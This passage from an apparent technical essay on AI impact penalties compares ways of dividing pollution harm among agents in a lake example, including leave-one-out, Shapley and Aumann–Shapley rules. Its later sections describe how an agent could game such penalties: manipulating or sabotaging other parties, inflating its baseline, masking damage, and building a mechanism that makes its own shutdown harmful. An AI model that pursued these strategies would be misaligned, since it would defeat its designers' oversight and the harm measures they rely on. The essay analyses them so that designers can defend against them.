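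In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov and colleagues objected to the straight path because it can pass through images where the network's marginal effects are mostly noise. They let the path bend around such regions. The path then depends on the function, so the method is no longer additive.

The Shapley value has a more direct use in research on groups of AI agents. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) traces sudden crises in simulated societies of language-model agents back to single actions. In the first simulation, ten agents decide how much to work and consume. In the second, ten traders buy and sell stock indices. In the third, twenty users of a social network react to one another's posts. An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk passes a threshold set by experts. The measure is the volatility of inflation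 in the economy, the volatility of prices in the market, and the spread of opinions in the social network.

Each action by each agent at each step is a player, so an average run of the economy simulation has about 338 players. To find the value of a set of actions, the simulator replaces all the other actions with safe ones and recalculates the risk. The baseline is a run in which every action is safe. Experts defined safe behaviour as working and consuming at a fixed rate of 0.8 in the economy simulation, keeping one's investments unchanged in the market simulation, and doing nothing in the social network simulation. The baseline is therefore inaction in the market and the social network, but not in the economy.

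The simulator repeats the remaining actions exactly, even when the agents would probably have acted differently in the altered circumstances. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) accounts for such responses by using the Shapley value to divide an action's effect among the agents whose later behaviour carries it forward. In an example where an AI and a clinician treat sepsis together, it attributes more of the effect to the AI's responses than to the clinician's.

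Tang and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. In small runs with 20 actions, the estimates matched the exact values almost perfectly. The full runs have more than ten times as many actions, so the estimates for them may be less accurate.

To test the results, Tang and colleagues replaced the three or ten actions with the highest shares with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. They repeated this for five language models and compared the Shapley value with four other ways of choosing actions, including random choice, asking a language model, and another method based on counterfactual simulation. When GPT-4o mini ran the economy, replacing the top ten actions lowered the risk by 45 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best alternative. The Shapley value did best in 24 of the 30 comparisons. In one economy, run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions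 with the highest shares raised the risk by 32 per cent, although the alternatives did worse.

One set of these results looks like a copying error. In the stock market, the figures for replacing three actions are identical to two decimal places for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods. The test checks only whether the shares identify actions worth removing, but a penalty requires the size of each share to be right as well.

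Tang and colleagues conclude that a small group of agents usually drives an extreme event, because the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, often exceeds 0.4 for the absolute values of the agents' shares. But if the shares were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the coefficient would still be about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The economy's values of 0.46 to 0.61 are clearly higher than that, while the social network's values of 0.33 to 0.40 are about what chance would produce.

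### The penalty written out

An Aumann–Shapley impact penalty for the factory on the lake would look like this:

reward = task reward − λS

S = (a − a₀) ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂a)(a₀ + t(a − a₀), o₀ + t(o − o₀)) dt

The agent discharges a and everybody else discharges o. Their baseline amounts are a₀ and o₀, and H(a, o) is the harm that a simulator predicts from the two amounts. S is the agent's share of the harm, and λ sets its weight in the reward. With a baseline of no discharge, the calculation has four steps:

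1. Record the agent's discharge and everybody else's.
2. Choose a few levels between zero and the actual amounts, such as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
3. At each level, run the simulator once with all discharges at that level and once with the agent's discharge slightly higher. Divide the extra harm by the extra discharge to get the marginal effect.
4. Average the marginal effects and multiply the result by the agent's discharge.

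Suppose the agent discharges 1 unit, the others discharge 9, and harm is the cube of the total, so the total harm is 1,000 units. The agent's marginal effects at the five levels are 3, 27, 75, 147 and 243. Their average is 99, close to the exact share of 100. Calculating it takes only ten runs of the simulator.

If harm is the square root of the total, the same five levels give 0.274 instead of the correct 0.316. The first drops of waste do much of the harm in clean water, and evenly spaced levels miss a lot of it, as they did with nitrogen oxides in Dunker's ozone model. Moving the levels towards zero, to 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81 per cent, and weighting them to match, gives 0.316. But these levels give 95 for the cubic share, so the designer needs to know roughly how harm grows with the total before choosing the levels.

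| Rule | Agent's share, harm = total³ | Agent's share, harm = √total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 271 | 0.162 |
| One-alone | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, others as one party | 136 | 0.581 |
| Shapley value, others as nine parties | 100 | 0.316 |
| Aumann–Shapley rule | 100 | 0.316 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 3.162 |

The choice of rule matters more here than it did for most of the climate figures. The agent's penalty under leave-one-out is 2.7 times its penalty under the Aumann–Shapley rule when harm accelerates, and about half when harm saturates. The Shapley value also depends on whether the other factories count as one party or nine, which might reflect only how the designer wrote the software.

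The baseline has a large effect under the Aumann–Shapley rule too. If 4 of the others' 9 units are natural run-off that the designer counts as background, the rule divides 1,000 − 64 = 936 units of harm among 6 units of discharge, and the agent's share rises from 100 to 156. If the designer treats all 9 units as background, only the agent's discharge changes along the path, so the formula reduces to leave-one-out and the agent's share is 271. An Aumann–Shapley penalty therefore differs from the usual inaction penalty because its baseline also leaves out the other parties' actions.

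The stepwise inaction baseline can produce either figure. Suppose the designer measures deviation by harm itself, and the agent releases its unit in ten equal steps while the others release 0.9 units at each step. Each charge compares the lake immediately after an action with the lake without that action. The charges add up to about 114 with ten steps and about 101 with a hundred smaller ones, and they approach 100 as the steps shrink further. In this case all the discharges rise in proportion over time, so they happen to follow the diagonal path.

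If the designer adds rollouts that include the others' later discharges, the charges add up to 271, the leave-one-out share. Without rollouts, the total depends on who discharged first. It is 1 if the agent finishes before the others start and 271 if it starts after they finish. Two designers who both say they use a stepwise inaction baseline could therefore charge the agent very different amounts for the same pollution.

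### What the designer must supply

The diagonal path requires quantities that can be scaled down. Half a tonne of waste makes sense, but half a deleted file or half a published message does not. One way round this is to scale the probability that each party acts. In the cubic example, if the agent acts with probability p and the others act together with probability q, the expected harm is

p(1 − q) · 1 + (1 − p)q · 729 + pq · 1,000

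The marginal effect of p is 1 + 270q. It averages 136 as both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, which equals the Shapley value when the others count as one party. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley rules agree on multilinear functions, and the expected value of any harm is a multilinear function of independent probabilities. For all-or-nothing actions, the Aumann–Shapley share therefore still depends on who counts as a party.

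The designer also needs a model that is reliable in conditions people may never have seen, such as the lake at a tenth of its present pollution. Chaotic environments make this harder. Lindner and colleagues note that almost any action can change the weather eventually, so an agent that predicts consequences in detail will find that everything it does has a large impact. The difference between two runs in step 3 of the calculation could then be mostly noise. Averaging over many runs would help, as would Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to describe the world only through a large number of broad variables, such as the air pressure in a city.

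The penalty also needs a harm function, H, which relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were attempts to avoid writing. A designer could combine the approaches by letting H be the deviation that all parties together cause in one of those measures, then dividing it among them with the Aumann–Shapley rule. The designer would still not have to list every harm in advance. The combination would need testing, particularly because the absolute value in attainable utility preservation can create kinks where the marginal effects do not exist.

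When all parties discharge the same substance, the designer can measure the total and subtract the agent's own discharge to get the rest. Errors in the total affect the agent's share, which in the cubic example could be anywhere from 81 to 121 if the others discharge between 8 and 10 units. When the substances differ, the designer needs the amount of each one. The others may also discharge more after the agent has acted, so the designer has to forecast their behaviour or wait to settle the charge.

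### Counting copies

A factory is a fairly clear unit, but one AI system can run as many copies at once. Suppose all 10 units in the lake come from ten copies of the same system, each discharging 1 unit. When harm is the cube of the total, leave-one-out gives each copy a penalty of 271, or 2,710 altogether, but the system's penalty is only 1,000 if the designer counts the copies as one agent. When harm is the square root of the total, the penalties add up to 1.62 for ten separate copies and 3.16 for a single agent. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the total penalty is 1,000 in the cube case and 3.16 in the square-root case, whether the designer counts one agent or ten.

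The Shapley value also depends on how many parties are counted. In the examples where the agent discharges 1 unit and the others discharge 9, running the agent as ten copies of 0.1 units each, while still treating the others as one party, raises its total share from 136 to 140 in the cubic example and from 0.581 to 0.726 in the square-root one. Tang and colleagues' method has a similar difficulty because its players are actions, so an agent that does the same thing in many small steps counts as many players.

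Splitting invariance keeps the total penalty the same however many copies there are, but an exemption for each agent can make the total depend on the number of copies. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method avoids this because it applies its tolerance, below which it assigns no blame, to the joint penalty. If a designer instead exempted each agent's first 100 units of harm, the ten copies in the cubic example could do all 1,000 units without penalty. New York's threshold of one billion tons left the same gap, since emissions divided among companies that each stayed below it would go uncharged.

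The designer must also decide whose discharge counts as the agent's own. Different customers may run copies of one model with different instructions, or an agent may pay a contractor to do the polluting. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the charge in the cubic example is 100 per unit whoever discharges it, so moving a unit from one account to another changes who is charged but not the total. But if the contractor has no account, its discharge counts as background, and the agent avoids the charge by outsourcing, as a firm can when a regulator counts only direct emissions.

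## What each rule would lead the AI agent to do

An AI agent learns from its impact penalty, so the penalty affects what the agent does next, whereas dividing up responsibility for last year's smog cannot change that smog. The size of the penalty matters less to the agent's behavior than its slope, which is how fast the penalty rises as the agent does more. In the lake example, the agent discharges 1 unit of waste, other factories discharge 9, and harm is either the cube or the square root of the total. The slopes below are calculated from the formulas, not measured from a trained agent's behavior.

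### The slope of each penalty

Let a be the agent's discharge and o everybody else's. When harm is (a + o)³, a little more waste from the agent adds harm at a rate of 3(a + o)² = 300 per unit. The leave-one-out penalty is (a + o)³ − o³. The agent's discharge does not affect the second term, so this penalty also rises at 300. The Aumann–Shapley penalty is a(a + o)², and its slope is

(a + o)² + 2a(a + o) = 100 + 20 = 120

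When harm is √(a + o), the true rate is 1/(2√10) = 0.158, and leave-one-out matches it again. The Aumann–Shapley penalty is a/√(a + o), with a slope of

1/√(a + o) − a/(2(a + o)^(3/2)) = 0.316 − 0.016 = 0.300

The agent therefore faces less than half the true rate when harm accelerates and nearly twice the true rate when it saturates. If all parties discharge the same substance, the slope is always

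(1 − s) × average harm per unit + s × marginal harm

where s is the agent's fraction of the total discharge, here one tenth. An agent that produces nearly all the waste gets nearly the right signal, while a small one responds mostly to the average. The designer could multiply the penalty by 2.5 to correct the cubic case, but the square-root case needs a factor of about 0.53, and both factors change with the amounts. A designer who can calculate the factor already knows the marginal harm and could use that instead.

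| Penalty | Slope, harm = total³ | Slope, harm = √total |
|---|---|---|
| True rise in harm | 300 | 0.158 |
| Leave-one-out | 300 | 0.158 |
| One-alone | 3 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value, others as one party | 151.5 | 0.329 |
| Shapley value, others as nine parties | 115.5 | 0.251 |
| Aumann–Shapley rule | 120 | 0.300 |
| Serial cost sharing, others as one party | 12 | 0.354 |
| Serial cost sharing, others as nine parties | 300 | 0.158 |

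When all ten factories are the same size, Moulin and Shenker's serial cost sharing formula makes the agent's share rise or fall by the full change in total harm if it discharges slightly more or less than the others. But beside one large factory, the agent pays half the harm that twice its own waste would cause if nothing else were in the lake. With cubic harm, it is then charged for almost none of the extra harm it causes by discharging more.

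Wrong slopes can eliminate most of the possible net gain, meaning task reward minus harm. Suppose harm is the cube of total discharge and any number of agents can open factories on an empty lake. Each factory discharges 1 unit and earns 200 units of task reward, on the same scale as harm. Under leave-one-out, the eighth agent opens its factory because its penalty is 169, but a ninth stays out because its penalty would be 217. The eight factories earn 1,600 and do 512 units of harm, for a net gain of 1,088, the largest that any number of factories can achieve. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, each of n agents has a penalty of n², so agents keep opening factories until there are fourteen, each with a penalty of 196. Together they earn 2,800 and do 2,744 units of harm, for a net gain of 56.

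When harm saturates, the Aumann–Shapley rule deters too much. If nine units are already in the lake and harm is the square root of the total, a tenth unit adds 0.162 to the harm. An agent that could gain 0.2 by releasing that unit would decline, because the rule would charge it 0.316.

### Why the shares and the signal conflict

Suppose a penalty is zero for an agent that discharges nothing and rises at the true rate from there. Adding up the slope gives

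∫₀ᵃ H′(x + o) dx = H(a + o) − H(o)

which is the leave-one-out penalty. No other penalty meets both conditions, and leave-one-out lacks completeness whenever harm is curved. A complete rule must therefore either have the wrong slope somewhere or charge or credit agents that discharge nothing.

Samet and Tauman found a similar conflict between the pricing axioms. They dropped completeness and strengthened positivity, so that prices cannot be negative if cost does not fall as quantities rise near the actual amounts, even if it falls at smaller amounts. The axioms then allow only prices proportional to marginal cost, rather than Aumann–Shapley prices. If a lake is already so polluted that more waste does no further harm, marginal-cost pricing charges nothing for another unit. That price correctly reflects the harm from the next discharge, but it would be absurd to use it to determine who ruined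 the lake.

Economists studying teams encountered this problem too. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that preventing free riding requires payments that do not add up to what the team produces. In the model, nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. Rasmusen explains that a member who shirks gets the full benefit of working less but bears only part of the lost output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also applies to the lake. If the designer cannot tell which of ten agents released an extra unit, every agent's penalty must rise by 300 to deter each of them, so total penalties rise by 3,000 when harm rises by 300.

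Rasmusen notes that the theorem can fail when team members are risk-averse. It also does not apply directly when the designer can measure each agent's discharge, but the argument from slopes covers that case.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved a related result for AI agents that act together over time. They divide blame for the shortfall between the group's performance and the best it could have achieved. They argue that, to give fair incentives, a rule should never blame an agent more for a change that improves the group's result while the others behave as before. No rule can guarantee this across a wide range of problems while also guaranteeing completeness, equal blame for agents with equal effects and no blame for agents with no effect. A rule can still have all four properties in a simple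 problem. In the lake example, the Aumann–Shapley penalty does at least fall when the agent's change improves the result.

The Shapley value fails the test in a grid world where one agent steers and a second can override it at a cost. The second agent's blame is the average of two amounts: what it could have gained by acting better with its actual partner, and what its policy would lose if the partner responded as well as possible. An agent can therefore get more blame for taking precautions against a careless partner, because a better partner would make them unnecessary.

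Leave-one-out passes that test but handles coordination poorly. In another of their environments, four agents all choose the wrong action. If any one of them could have fixed the problem alone, each of the four gets all the blame. If the solution needed two agents, none gets any. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation, which calculates how much each possible group could have improved the result, divides that equally among the members who matter, and averages over the groups. It never assigns too much blame in total, but it assigns less of the shortfall when the solution needs more agents: about 100 per cent for one agent, 73 for two, 33 for three and 7 for four.

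### Whether a penalty has to add up

Telephone bills must recover the cost of the service, but nobody collects an AI agent's penalties, so they need not add up to its total impact. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, similarly saw no a priori reason why payments by farms that pollute a river should equal the damage. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river but not each farm's contribution, and the weather makes the total vary. Segerson proposed charging every farm according to how far the total exceeds a target, with a subsidy when it falls below.

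The payments can far exceed the value of the improvement they reward. At a rate of 300, ten agents would earn 3,000 between them for reducing the lake's waste from a target of 10 units to 9, an improvement worth 271. Segerson's alternatives are a fixed fine whenever pollution exceeds the target, which requires no subsidies, or a combination of that fine and the rate-based payments. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) studies the burden on firms when each pays tax on everybody's emissions. An AI agent has no money to lose, but a large penalty could still make it refuse worthwhile tasks.

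Lawyers and supply-chain researchers have both concluded that setting the right incentives can require holding the parties responsible for more, in total, than the harm they caused. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* notes that strict liability can be efficient if each party faces 100 per cent of the damages, rather than the two splitting them. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* finds that firms reduce emissions by the right amount only if the regulator allocates more emissions than the chain produced. An earlier version of that paper, *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* by Caro, Corbett and colleagues, calls the usual concern with avoiding double counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives.

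A refund can sometimes make leave-one-out penalties add up. With ten agents that each discharge 1 unit and cubic harm, each penalty is 271. The designer expands the cube of the other nine agents' total and refunds an eighth of the terms that involve two agents, plus two sevenths of those that involve three:

216/8 + 2 × 504/7 = 27 + 144 = 171

Each agent then pays 100, and the penalties sum to 1,000. The slope remains 300 because the refund does not depend on the agent's own discharge. But an agent that discharged nothing while nine others polluted would also receive 171. The method works for the cube with any amounts and at least four agents, but no refund of this kind is exact for the square root.

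Completeness matters more when one decision covers several parties. If one system runs all ten factories and earns 200 from each, they earn 2,000 in total and do 1,000 units of harm, so running them is better than closing them. Separate leave-one-out penalties, which total 2,710, would lead the system to close them all, while the Aumann–Shapley total of 1,000 would not.

### What the agent can learn from

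The designer could also charge the agent for the whole harm, whoever caused it. With cubic harm the penalty would be 1,000, but its slope would still be 300. Subtracting the 729 units of harm that the others would do anyway gives the leave-one-out penalty of 271 and leaves the agent's best choice unchanged.

The subtraction makes learning easier because, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains, it removes some of the "noise" from other agents' activity. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls rewards of this kind difference utilities and reports that they always align an agent's interest with the group's. If the others' discharge varies between 8 and 10 units, total harm varies by 602 units, the leave-one-out penalty by 114, and the Aumann–Shapley penalty by 40, though the Aumann–Shapley signal is also weaker in about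 the same proportion.

Researchers have begun to use such rewards with language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver answers. The Thinker's reward is based on how much better the pair does than the Solver alone. In the main comparison, all four base models were 1 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate on a standard set of mathematics problems than with a shared reward. On another set, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent for one model. The method also used extra computation, so this is only modest evidence for leave-one-out. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases training rewards on the Shapley value instead.

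### Restraining the others, or encouraging them

Both penalties also depend on how much the other factories discharge. With cubic harm, the leave-one-out penalty rises with their discharge at a rate of 3(a + o)² − 3o² = 57 per unit, and the Aumann–Shapley penalty at 2a(a + o) = 20. If the others cut their discharge from 9 units to 8, the agent's penalty falls from 271 to 217 under leave-one-out and from 100 to 81 under Aumann–Shapley. Under either rule, an agent that can influence the other factories lowers its own penalty by getting them to discharge less.

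With square-root harm, the two rates are −0.009 and −0.016, so the agent's penalty falls when the others pollute more. If their pollution rose from 9 units to 20, total harm would rise from 3.16 to 4.58, but the agent's penalty would fall from 0.162 to 0.110 under leave-one-out and from 0.316 to 0.218 under the Aumann–Shapley rule. An agent with good access to its neighbours could therefore reduce its penalty by persuading them to pollute.

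Even an agent without any influence can choose where to discharge waste. When harm saturates, both rules charge less for dumping waste in a lake that is already dirty. This keeps total harm down but concentrates waste among people who already live with the most pollution.

These calculations charge the others for their own discharge even when the agent caused it to change. A designer could instead simulate how the others would have behaved without the agent. Persuading them to discharge 20 units instead of 9 would then raise the agent's leave-one-out penalty to √21 − √9 = 1.58. With cubic harm, persuading them to cut from 9 units to 8 would lower the penalty to zero. But the agent could also reduce it to zero by sabotaging a competitor that discharges 1 unit.

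The penalty could instead use a forecast of the others' discharge, fixed before the agent acts. The agent then gains nothing by helping or hindering them, but it also isn't penalized for pollution it provokes from others, and Aumann–Shapley shares no longer add up to the actual harm. For an agent capable of sabotage or manipulation, a fixed forecast with a separate penalty for interference seems safer. Attainable utility preservation might supply that penalty, since it penalizes changes in what an agent can do.

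### Lowering the penalty without reducing harm

The Aumann–Shapley share can fall as a party emits more, as it did for two gases whose joint harm is xy/(x + y). If the other party releases 1 unit, the share of an agent that releases x is x/(1 + x)², and its slope is

(1 − x)/(1 + x)³

The slope is negative beyond 1 unit. At 3 units it is −0.031, although harm is still rising at 0.0625 per unit. The agent would therefore gain by releasing gas that serves no purpose. Leave-one-out avoids this problem here because it charges the agent for all the harm, which always rises with x.

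A defender of the Aumann–Shapley rule can reply that it rewards extra pollution only when contributions differ in kind and the marginal effect declines, and that a designer can check for these conditions in advance. The designer could also charge the highest share that any smaller discharge would have produced. This would remove the reward for extra pollution, but pollution beyond 1 unit would not increase the share, and the shares would no longer add up to the total. Friedman and Moulin's theorem rules out a better fix among additive rules that satisfy the dummy axiom and keep average cost pricing.

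Negative shares create a different incentive. Suppose the other factories release 9 units of acid, the agent adds 1 unit of lime, and harm is the square of the acid that remains. The lime lowers harm from 81 to 64. The agent's share is −17 under leave-one-out and −8 under the Aumann–Shapley rule, so subtracting it as a penalty raises the agent's reward. If the others release 12 units of acid instead, the shares become −23 and −11, so the agent again gains when the others pollute more.

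The credit is fair if the lime repairs the lake. It is dangerous if the agent only hides the damage, or if the remedy does harm that the designer did not measure, as sulphur pollution masks warming but damages lungs. A designer could set negative shares to zero, much as relative reachability counts only losses, but then the agent would never get credit for a real clean-up. Penalising each kind of harm separately would stop the reduction in warming from offsetting the lung damage. Predicting harm over a long period would include damage that is hidden only for a short time.

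An agent can also lower its penalty by raising the baseline. Suppose the designer sets the baseline by observing the lake during a trial period without penalties. If the agent discharges 3 units during the trial and 1 afterwards, with the others constant at 9, its share of the change in harm is 1,000 − 1,728 = −728 under both rules, because only its own discharge changes. Its share would be zero if it had discharged 1 unit throughout.

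A baseline of inaction from the present moment creates a worse incentive, because the agent can lower its penalty by making its own absence dangerous. It could build a gate that releases 5 units of other parties' stored waste if the agent ever stops work. Without the agent, the lake would then contain 14 units and suffer 2,744 units of harm, so the leave-one-out penalty would fall from 271 to 1,000 − 2,744 = −1,744, making the agent look useful.

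Li and colleagues proved that, in training, subtracting the result without an agent does not bias what the agent learns, provided that this result does not depend on the agent's own actions. Their Thinker meets this condition because the Solver makes its separate attempt from the original question alone. An agent that runs a factory for years would not meet it if each new baseline started from circumstances the agent had helped create.

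The best remedy is to fix the baseline before the agent can affect it. If the designer compares the lake with one where the agent never acted, the comparison lake has no gate, so the penalty is 271 again. The Aumann–Shapley rule with a fixed baseline of no discharge also resists this trick, because its path never includes a world where the agent suddenly stops. Both approaches need a model that remains reliable far from current conditions. A baseline of inaction from the start can also still reward the agent for harmfully undoing what it has done, as with the rescued vase.

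### One rule for the reward, another for the accounts

A designer can use one number for training and another for accounting. The agent's reward could include a leave-one-out penalty, with a fixed baseline, for the harm its next action would add. Once the harm has occurred, an accountant could use the Aumann–Shapley rule to divide the cost of restoring the lake among the factories' operators. In the cubic case, each of ten equal agents would face a penalty of 271 during training, and each operator would pay for 100 of the 1,000 units of harm. The penalty has to be based on forecasts, while the accountant can wait for measurements.

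GHG Protocol, which publishes standards for reporting greenhouse gas emissions, is considering a similar separation for electricity. An inventory assigns a company the emissions associated with the electricity it uses, while a consequential method estimates how much an action changes emissions across the grid. In the earlier example, where wind supplies the first 10 of 40 units and coal the rest, average emissions are 0.75 tonnes per unit, but using one unit less cuts emissions by one tonne.

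In October 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) opened separate consultations on the two kinds of accounting. According to ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Releases Draft Update to Framework for Reporting Scope 2 Emissions*, the organisation argues that separate reporting would keep inventories consistent and comparable between companies. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), published in July 2026, summarises the responses on consequential methods. GHG Protocol says the responses will inform a proposed framework in which companies may report the effects of their actions in a separate statement. The framework concerns what companies disclose and does not address how to train an AI agent.

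The main weakness of using two rules is that the rule used for accounting can also create incentives. If operators pay their Aumann–Shapley shares in money, an operator's bill in the cubic case rises by only 120 for each extra unit its factory discharges, while the agent's penalty rises by 300. An operator who earns 200 from each unit would then have a reason to weaken the penalty. A regulator could make the stricter penalty a condition of running the agent, but it would have to inspect the training to enforce this. It could instead charge operators their leave-one-out shares and give each the refund of 171, so that their bills add up to the harm and still rise at the true rate. Operators that discharged nothing would also receive payments, so the regulator would need a strict rule about who counts as an operator on the lake.
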